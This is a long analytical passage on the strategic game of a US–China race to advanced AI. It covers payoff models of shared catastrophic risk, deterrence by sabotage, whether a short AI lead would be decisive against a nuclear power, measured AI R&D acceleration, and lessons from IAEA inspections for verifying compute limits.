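When c is 1, a country does better by speeding up, no matter what its rival does. When c is 3, it does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious too.

A greater shared danger also reduces how much a country needs to trust its rival, which makes agreement easier. In the model, caution is the better choice when the chance that the rival is cautious exceeds the gain from speeding up divided by c. With a gain of 2, that threshold is 67% when c is 3 but only 10% when c is 20. It never reaches zero, because a country whose rival is already racing adds nothing to the danger by speeding up too.

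Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Before it arrives, caution might bring slightly larger gains, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products. When c is 1, speeding up alone brings a net gain of 1 if AGI arrives. Suppose caution brings 0.25 more in any round when it doesn't. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, speeding up gains 0.1 on average and loses 0.225, so caution is better. If the chance is 50%, speeding up gains 0.5 and loses 0.125, so speeding up is better.

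Cooperation may therefore become harder as AGI gets closer. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026) gives the related reason that less time remains to punish a cheat. It also finds that fear of catastrophe deters only some cheating. A government may refrain from cheating that would endanger its own country, but if it only wants to reach AGI first, others must be able to catch it cheating to deter it.

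### When the danger does not slow the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger will not restrain countries once a race is under way. Suppose AGI costs 1 to build and is worth 3 to the first country that deploys it, but nothing to the other. It works safely with 90% probability, and otherwise both countries suffer a disaster worth −20. A country that deploys first expects

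0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = −0.3.

A country that lets its rival deploy first expects −0.1 × 20 = −2. Deploying first also has a negative expected value, but it is 1.7 higher than waiting. If the disaster were worth −200, deploying first would be worth −18.3 and waiting −20. The difference would still be 1.7, because the disaster harms both countries equally whichever one causes it.

Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't attack will probably survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AI race Tan describes, waiting offers no protection. Tan also expects a smaller AI disaster to change little, since the prize for winning would remain. If Tan is right, an accident is unlikely to bring governments to agree.

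A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has even more reason to race. Suppose the United States thinks its own AGI would be 95% safe and China's only 90%. By deploying first, it would lower the chance of disaster by five percentage points. If it values a disaster at −20, that reduction is worth 1, but if it values a disaster at −200, the reduction is worth 10. The worse the United States thinks a disaster would be, the more reason it has to deploy first. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

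Tan's result is more compatible with RAND's than it seems. Tan compares deploying first with letting a rival deploy, and leaves out the case where both hold back. In RAND's model, too, the size of the danger makes no difference to a country that is certain its rival will race. A shared danger can help sustain an agreement, but it may do little to stop a race that has already begun.

Both models assume that one country cannot reduce the danger by being careful alone, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that it can. In its model, a country that pauses to work on safety may still build superintelligence first, and its system will then be safe. A country that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

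The paper's formulas give the results below for a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Even race | Leader has a 95% chance of winning if both pause |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Leader pauses, laggard races |
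| 3.9 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it trusts the other to | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

So a large enough danger can stop an even race without any trust, contrary to Tan. Whether this could happen with real AI depends on whether a cautious country could still finish first.

The side that is behind is the main obstacle in the lopsided race, because it has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners on safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found similar behaviour.

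An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because it preserves the balance of power. The table partly supports this. When a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, only evenly matched rivals can agree to pause. When it is between 3.9 and 8.9 times as bad, unequal rivals can pause without trusting each other, but evenly matched rivals still need trust.

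Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because a country that cuts corners can be less sure of winning. Doubling the technical uncertainty in the model lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in the climate experiments, where players who did not know how much they had to contribute often gave too little.

### More teams and more information

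Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of race well before the current one, in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2016. In their model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose.

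Suppose two teams each think that losing to the other would be as bad as a disaster. One leads by 0.2 in skill. If it chooses a safety level of 0.5, its rival can win by choosing anything below 0.3. The leader then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and its rival can cut again. This stops only when the rival's safety level is 0 and the leader's is 0.2, at which point the leader wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

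Adding teams tends to make this worse because the best two are usually closer in skill. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between them is one third with two teams and one sixth with five, so the average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%.

More surprisingly, Armstrong and his co-authors found that the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's abilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell exactly how much safety it must give up to win. Without that knowledge, it might take a large risk and still lose, or take one when it would have won anyway.

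Later models support the finding about the number of teams but qualify the other findings. *To regulate or not* (2019) points out that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one team that ignores safety, and that team then wins the race. If each team has a 10% chance of ignoring safety, the chance that at least one does is 19% with two teams and 65% with ten.

Abraham and colleagues cite more recent work in which changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. The effect also depends on what they learn. One side may speed up if it hears that its rival is almost level with it, but proof that the rival is keeping an agreement gives it the assurance it needs.

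In the early model, a disaster was also no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a disaster can be much worse than that, so even bitter enemies can agree to pause.

### Whether governments believe in the danger

The same paper cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extreme disaster, which is above the 8% needed in the example at the start of this section. But governments decide whether their countries race, and they will act on their own estimates of the risk.

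Chinese officials seem less worried than many American AI executives. In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay, Chan (2026) writes that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement is still far off, partly because they have less computing power. Policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Chan sees only limited signs that the government is starting to take large-scale dangers more seriously.

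If the American government put d at 0.1 and the Chinese government put it at 0.02, China would race whatever the United States did. The United States would expect this and race as well. An agreement based on shared danger therefore depends on the less worried government.

The White House may not be much more worried, and it has little trust in China. Trump's adviser David Sacks rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026).

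### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might restrain a government that does not fear its own AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises their reasoning, a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone, so it would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb them and their power supply. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence alone.

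In the first example, a government that put d at 0.02 expected 4.5 from winning. Suppose that sabotage would stop its project with probability k and leave it with nothing. Racing is then worth 4.5(1 − k), which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if k is above one third. The government can therefore prefer restraint because it believes its rival is willing and able to attack, even if it doesn't believe its own AI is dangerous.

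That willingness is open to doubt. The first danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that an attack on American data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. A government that expects its rival to avoid such a war will not be deterred. An article in AI Frontiers replies that sabotage can be a proportionate response to a bid for complete power, and that governments will come to accept this, just as they accepted mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. That is a fair point, but the superpowers took years to work out stable nuclear deterrence and went through several dangerous crises on the way.

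Governments might use sabotage not only to stop a bid for superintelligence but also to gain an advantage by disrupting a rival while continuing their own work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models this as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could emerge once the model includes the growing risk of a catastrophe, a danger both countries share.

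Other researchers at RAND want to rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, drawing on changes that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

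However, resilience may weaken deterrence by sabotage. If better protection reduced k from 40% to 20% in the example, racing would be worth 3.6 instead of 2.7, and the confident government would race after all. A country whose data centres could survive an attack would have less reason to strike first in a crisis, but it would also risk less by making its own bid for superintelligence.

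## Would a lead in AI really be decisive?

People who argue for racing to superintelligence, or for sabotaging a rival's attempt, assume that the first country to build it could dominate the others. Chatham House, a London think tank, says opponents of a slowdown often assume this too. But rivals might catch up before the leader could do much with its lead. Better AI might also not be enough to dominate a country with nuclear weapons.

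### How a lead grows

AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China on the same path, and AI speeds up research so that ability doubles in the first 12 months, again in the next six, again in the next three, and so on.

| Month | American ability | Chinese ability | American systems are better by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
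| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 |

China is always six months behind, but the gap in capability between American and Chinese systems keeps growing. If capability doubled every 12 months, American systems would stay 1.4 times as good as Chinese ones. If each doubling took twice as long as the last, that factor would fall to 1.2 by month 36.

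Faster research does not by itself put China more months behind. The gap grows only if China takes longer than the United States to make the same advances, perhaps because it has fewer chips. A six-month lead is decisive only if the United States can do something irreversible within six months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep speeding up without any more researchers or chips. Suppose a company's algorithms become 1% more efficient. That directly changes the pace of further improvement by a%, where a is low if good ideas are getting harder to find. It also makes the company's AI b% more capable, and each extra 1% of capability raises the pace of improvement by c%. Progress speeds up by itself when

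a + bc > 1.

If a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8, the total is 0.8, and percentage growth gradually slows. If c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and growth accelerates.

The real values are very uncertain. The paper roughly calculates that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but it is rising.

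### Evidence from inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

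Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, that use alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the speed-up was only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

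METR found a similar trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, also from November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers.

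At that rate, a company seven months behind a rival with a 27-hour horizon would have a horizon of about seven hours, or a quarter of its rival's. When METR first published its estimates in 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, so the same delay would have left the follower with about half the leader's horizon.

Real research is harder than METR's test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

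In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He says that real tasks are much messier than benchmarks and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. That is a good reason to distrust simple extrapolation from a 27-hour horizon, but OpenAI's agents still doubled their success rate on the shorter tasks in seven months.

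Tasks that AI does badly could also limit how much it speeds up research. If a quarter of the work has to proceed at human speed, AI cannot make the whole process more than four times as fast, however quickly it does the rest. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

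OpenAI said in its September post *Research acceleration* that it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models what could follow if AI took over AI research completely. It gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress would then happen in a year or less, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress would. These odds depend on assumptions about three uncertain parameters.

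METR measured something much less dramatic. If every company doubled its pace and held it there, a company seven months behind would trail by 14 months of progress at the old pace, and the gap would not grow further. If only the leader doubled its pace, its lead would grow each year by a year of progress at the old pace. The first case seems closer to the truth because rivals can also use AI in their research, though they would start later and with weaker models.

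### How far behind are Chinese companies?

The research group Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular ranking based on people's votes fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

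Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, wrote in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the difference was already marginal for many practical uses, such as summarising documents and writing routine code.

These comparisons cover only models that companies have released. According to Rodriguez, three of the Anthropic models METR studied were better than any the public had seen. The American lead may therefore be longer than it appears from released models. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but outsiders know even less about those.

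Rivals have caught up quickly even when a company tried to keep its methods secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later and published its method.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that full disclosure "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Part of the company's lead is therefore knowledge that a spy or a departing employee could take to a rival.

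Chips are harder to copy. Kahl estimates that American companies control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies about 10%. This advantage could matter more as research becomes automated, because a country with seven times the computing power can run roughly seven times as many AI researchers.

Better algorithms partly make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.6 each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's computing power could repeat the leader's work about two years later, if it knew the same methods. That is much longer than the gap Epoch measured, so China could fall further behind if chips become the main limit on progress.

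Kahl doubts that the AI race has a single finish line. The United States might lead in the most advanced models while China leads in putting AI into robots, factories and vehicles. He expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity without a clear winner. This reading of the competition so far is plausible, but it would be less convincing if the best models could also design better robots and factories.

### Using a lead against a nuclear power

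Even a long lead in AI might not let the United States dominate China. James Fearon argues this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He notes that the United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more nuclear weapons than North Korea, but cannot safely invade because North Korea might destroy a few cities in return.

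To escape that threat, an AI-armed country would need to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or block nearly all of those that survived. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores all at once, using thousands of pieces of equipment that had never worked together in a real attack.

Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of China's 620 or so warheads, independently of the others. About six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99⁶²⁰, or about 0.2%. Even at 99.9% per warhead, the chance would be only 54%.

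A cyberattack on the command system might stop all the missiles at once, so the failures might not be independent. Fearon replies that countries can disconnect their command systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and that the damage would probably be temporary. If its rival had a perfect missile defence, a country could smuggle bombs into the rival's cities or deliver them by underwater drone. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but says the country might then have several bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

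Fearon also stresses how slowly new ideas become working weapons. An AI might design a new drone swarm, but people would still have to build factories, and armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. This usually takes years, and the leading country may have only months before a rival catches up. Software weapons are an exception, since a country can use them almost as soon as it has written them.

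His argument is much less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. It also does not rule out serious harm short of conquest. Nuclear rivals can still compete over places such as Taiwan by taking greater risks, and a country with better AI might be more willing to take them.

### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The United States had an enormous military lead over its main rival, the Soviet Union, from July 1945 to August 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. That lead did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and it gave American diplomats surprisingly little leverage.

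One reason is that the American arsenal was small. It held nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none of the 1947 bombs was ready to use, and that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one.

The United States had about 170 atomic bombs by mid-1949. That May, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities and concluded that it might kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But the committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

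James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the atomic bomb would make Soviet diplomats easier to deal with. When he met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London in September 1945, Molotov joked about the bomb, and the conference ended without agreement. Stalin tightened his control over Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied until the blockade ended in May 1949.

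The American nuclear monopoly may have deterred Stalin from shooting down the planes supplying West Berlin or attacking Western Europe, though it is hard to know whether he would have done either without it.

American leaders also misjudged how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to build a bomb, partly because he believed it lacked uranium. The United States and Britain tried to buy up the world's high-grade ore, much as Washington now restricts exports of advanced chips. Soviet engineers used poorer ore from Central Asia and Eastern Europe instead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a month after the CIA had put the most likely date at mid-1953.

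The only reliable way to prevent the Soviet Union from building an atomic bomb would have been a war. Some Americans proposed one, but the Truman administration was unwilling to kill millions of people and risk losing Western Europe in order to keep its lead.

A self-improving AI would help build its successor, whereas owning ten bombs did not help the United States build the eleventh any faster. If AI compressed ten years of progress into one, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of progress at the old pace, longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted. AI might also let a government cripple a rival's research by attacking its computer networks without killing anyone, which would be much more tempting than the war Truman rejected.

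But the follower would need only seven months to catch up if the leader did not interfere, and factories and armies would not necessarily speed up along with the software. China could also answer an American attack with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1946. A lead of months over China would probably be decisive only if AI provided a way around those weapons almost immediately. That seems unlikely, though less so if progress becomes self-sustaining than if it stays at twice its old pace.

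### When governments only believe in a decisive lead

An agreement can fail even if no lead would be decisive. Karl Mueller argues in another chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears a disarming first strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a country in this position could feel it had to strike first.

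The belief that a lead in AI would be decisive can cause a race even if neither government holds it. Suppose the United States and China both privately think that no lead would be decisive. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each, racing is worth 2.4 whatever the other does, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. Each will hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that the other will. But suppose each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other believes in a decisive lead and will race for it. Each is then at most 75% sure that the other will hold back, so both race. Each will probably take the other's racing as proof that the other believed in a decisive lead.

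Secrecy makes such mistakes more likely. Chinese officials can read METR's conclusion that Anthropic is moving twice as fast, but not most of the evidence for it, so they may assume the worst. Public reassurances may not help much. Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold for AI-driven research, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they already had.

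Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when governments are unsure how close their rivals are to AGI. She argues that a faster and more open race could be safer because it would shorten this period. But companies in a race have strong reasons to hide what their rivals most want to know, as Anthropic's redactions show. Racing faster would shorten the uncertainty, but it wouldn't necessarily make anyone more open, and it would leave less time to correct mistakes.

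Governments have made serious mistakes of this kind before. In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting about Soviet missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States went ahead with a huge missile programme anyway. By 1962 it had a large lead, which Khrushchev tried to offset by putting missiles in Cuba.

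## Could cheating on an AI agreement be caught in time?

Satellites ended the missile-gap scare because Soviet launch sites were large enough to photograph. Countries that agreed to limit advanced AI would also need to see what the others were doing, and to see it early. Such an agreement is safe if

detection time + response time < breakout time,

because the others can then stop a cheat before it wins.

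Suppose a secret AI project needs four months, and inspectors visit at the end of each month with a 50% chance of noticing it. If other countries need one month to respond, a discovery on any of the first three visits comes in time, and the project has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of finishing before they can respond. If they need three months, only a discovery on the first visit comes in time, and the project's chance rises to 50%. In the earlier example, cheating became worthwhile at a 44% chance of success. A slow response can therefore ruin an agreement even if inspectors are just as likely to notice cheating on each visit.

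Smallpox was easy to catch in time, because its visible rash and slow spread let health workers contain an outbreak before it grew.

### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

The IAEA's inspectors check nuclear material much as auditors check a company's accounts. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material. Inspectors weigh and measure it, put tamper-evident seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg, it should end with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 100 kg, the country has to explain what happened to the other 10 kg.

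The agency measures such losses against a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics say a skilled designer could now use less.

*Timely detection* means noticing that nuclear material is missing before a country can turn it into a bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which need more processing. But the agency estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days. A month may be too long for the most dangerous material if the rest of the bomb is ready.

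Measurement errors also matter at large plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors there cannot rely on weighing alone.

This system missed Iraq's secret work on uranium enrichment. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors found nothing wrong at the sites it had declared, but the enrichment work was happening elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors checked that fuel only about twice a year, and Iraq hoped to have a bomb by April 1991, but the Gulf War stopped the programme. In 1997 the IAEA adopted stronger rules, which let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice in countries that accept them.

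Inspectors caught North Korea quickly, and other countries had plenty of time to respond, but they had no response that worked and that they were willing to carry out. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but laboratory tests of the inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. It refused to let the inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and it tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after they had found the discrepancy.

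In 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant. Years of sanctions and negotiations led to a deal in 2015. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock, which lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The United States withdrew in 2018, although, as Wasil and colleagues note, inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Iran then exceeded the limits. By June 2025, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors had reported the growing stock all along, but they lost track of it after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month.

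The IAEA cannot punish violations itself, so it reports them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The United States and China each have a veto on the Council, so it could not enforce an AI agreement against either of them.

Germ weapons are much harder to inspect because the work looks like medical research, which helped the Soviet Union hide its programme. From this and other cases, Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. They point out that the Biological Weapons Convention, unlike the nuclear and chemical agreements, has no inspectors. The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for it, partly because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets.

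Wasil and colleagues also recommend rules that governments can update as technology changes, and benefits for countries that join, such as the IAEA's help with civilian nuclear energy. These suggestions are sensible, but inspectors are not enough on their own. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has many inspectors, and still used chemical weapons afterward.

### What inspectors could count in AI

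Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI to plutonium. Developers train the most capable models on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in large data centres. A hundred thousand chips use roughly 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and power companies know who uses the electricity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes this dependence on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure as an advantage for governance.

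Inspectors could start with the companies that supply AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the best ones. Recording chips as they leave a few factories is easier than finding millions of them later. China makes some chips of its own, so inspectors would have to count those too.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computing power anyone could use to train a model, and would check compliance by tracking chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, says that inspectors could now or soon check how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and whether the developer is using it to train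 models or to run them.

Counting chips does not show what each chip is doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Suppose a company says it uses 20% for AI research, but auditors can account for only 70% of its chips. The other 30% could also be used for AI research, so the real figure could be as high as 50%. Lifland therefore argues that nearly every limit on AI research short of shutting down the chips depends on such audits. Martin and Kelly's case for mutual restraint also relies on outside auditors.

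Inspectors can also talk to people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Some use security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on staff, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Independent layers help because a cheat has to get past all of them. If three independent layers each had a 40% chance of catching a project, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 78% (1 − 0.6³). Insiders exposed the Soviet germ programme, but only after many years, so an AI agreement could not depend on them alone.

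Limiting what a model can do would be harder than limiting the computing power used to train it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an American institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, says that AI capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Inspectors could measure precisely how much computing power a training run used and still not know how dangerous the resulting model was.

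Large data centres take months to build, which gives other countries time to detect them. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took about four months to install 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis, which was unusually fast. Training a model on them takes months more. Other countries would have at least half a year to notice if a country had to do both, but a country that already had the data centre could start training at once. An agreement would therefore need to monitor existing data centres almost continuously.

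Another approach is to slow down any country that breaks the agreement. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models for about ten years. Chipmakers would instead produce chips that run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, who helped write the proposal, explain it in Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A country that left the agreement would have to make new training chips before it could expand its training. But the world already has millions of chips that can train models, and inspectors would still have to watch those.

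### Why a fixed limit loosens

A finished AI model is a computer file, so someone can copy it and leave the original in place. Unlike a theft of plutonium, this leaves no missing material for an auditor to find. Whoever has the copy still needs chips to run it on a large scale, but can skip the expensive training that inspectors are best placed to notice.

Developers also need less computing power each year to get the same result. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a test has fallen about 13-fold a year, or about 169-fold over two years.

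Suppose that building a dangerous model takes 100 units of computing power today, and an agreement lets anyone use 1 unit without inspection. The table shows how many units the same model would need later if the requirement falls at Epoch's rate, or at the slower rate of 2.6-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues give for matching GPT-2.

| Years after the agreement | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 2.6-fold a year |
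|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 15 |

At Epoch's rate, the limit has stopped working within two years. At the slower rate it lasts almost five.

The slower rate is probably the better guide to a limit on training, because Epoch measured the cost of getting answers from finished models, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips. Epoch's rate is more relevant to a limit on how much AI a country can run. For any given level of performance, the fall also slows over time, from 66% a quarter at first to 32% a quarter after two years, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, a Turkish newspaper article about Epoch's study. Even at 32% a quarter, the same performance becomes almost five times cheaper each year.

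Governments could keep lowering the limit on computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts revise it whenever a model matches earlier ones with less computing power. The European Union's AI Act already lets the Commission change its threshold without a new law. But a falling limit would eventually cover ordinary companies and universities, so inspectors would have far more places to check.

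The alternative is to slow the research that makes AI more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, since progress in one can make up for limits on another. But a new algorithm may begin as an idea on a whiteboard, and researchers can test some ideas on a few chips. Inspecting such work would be more like inspecting biology laboratories than weighing plutonium.

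### When inspectors learn too much

A state can prove that it is complying with an arms agreement by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why states so rarely limit their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is what else the inspectors would learn. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to catch a violation without seeing so much that their government could gain an advantage in a war or arms race.

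In Coe and Vaynman's model, a country that arms in secret has a chance λ of succeeding in each round. If it has not yet succeeded, inspectors have a chance τ of catching it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the country will comply if

[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the most the other side can offer for compliance, G is how much better off the country is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is what a country that cheats can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

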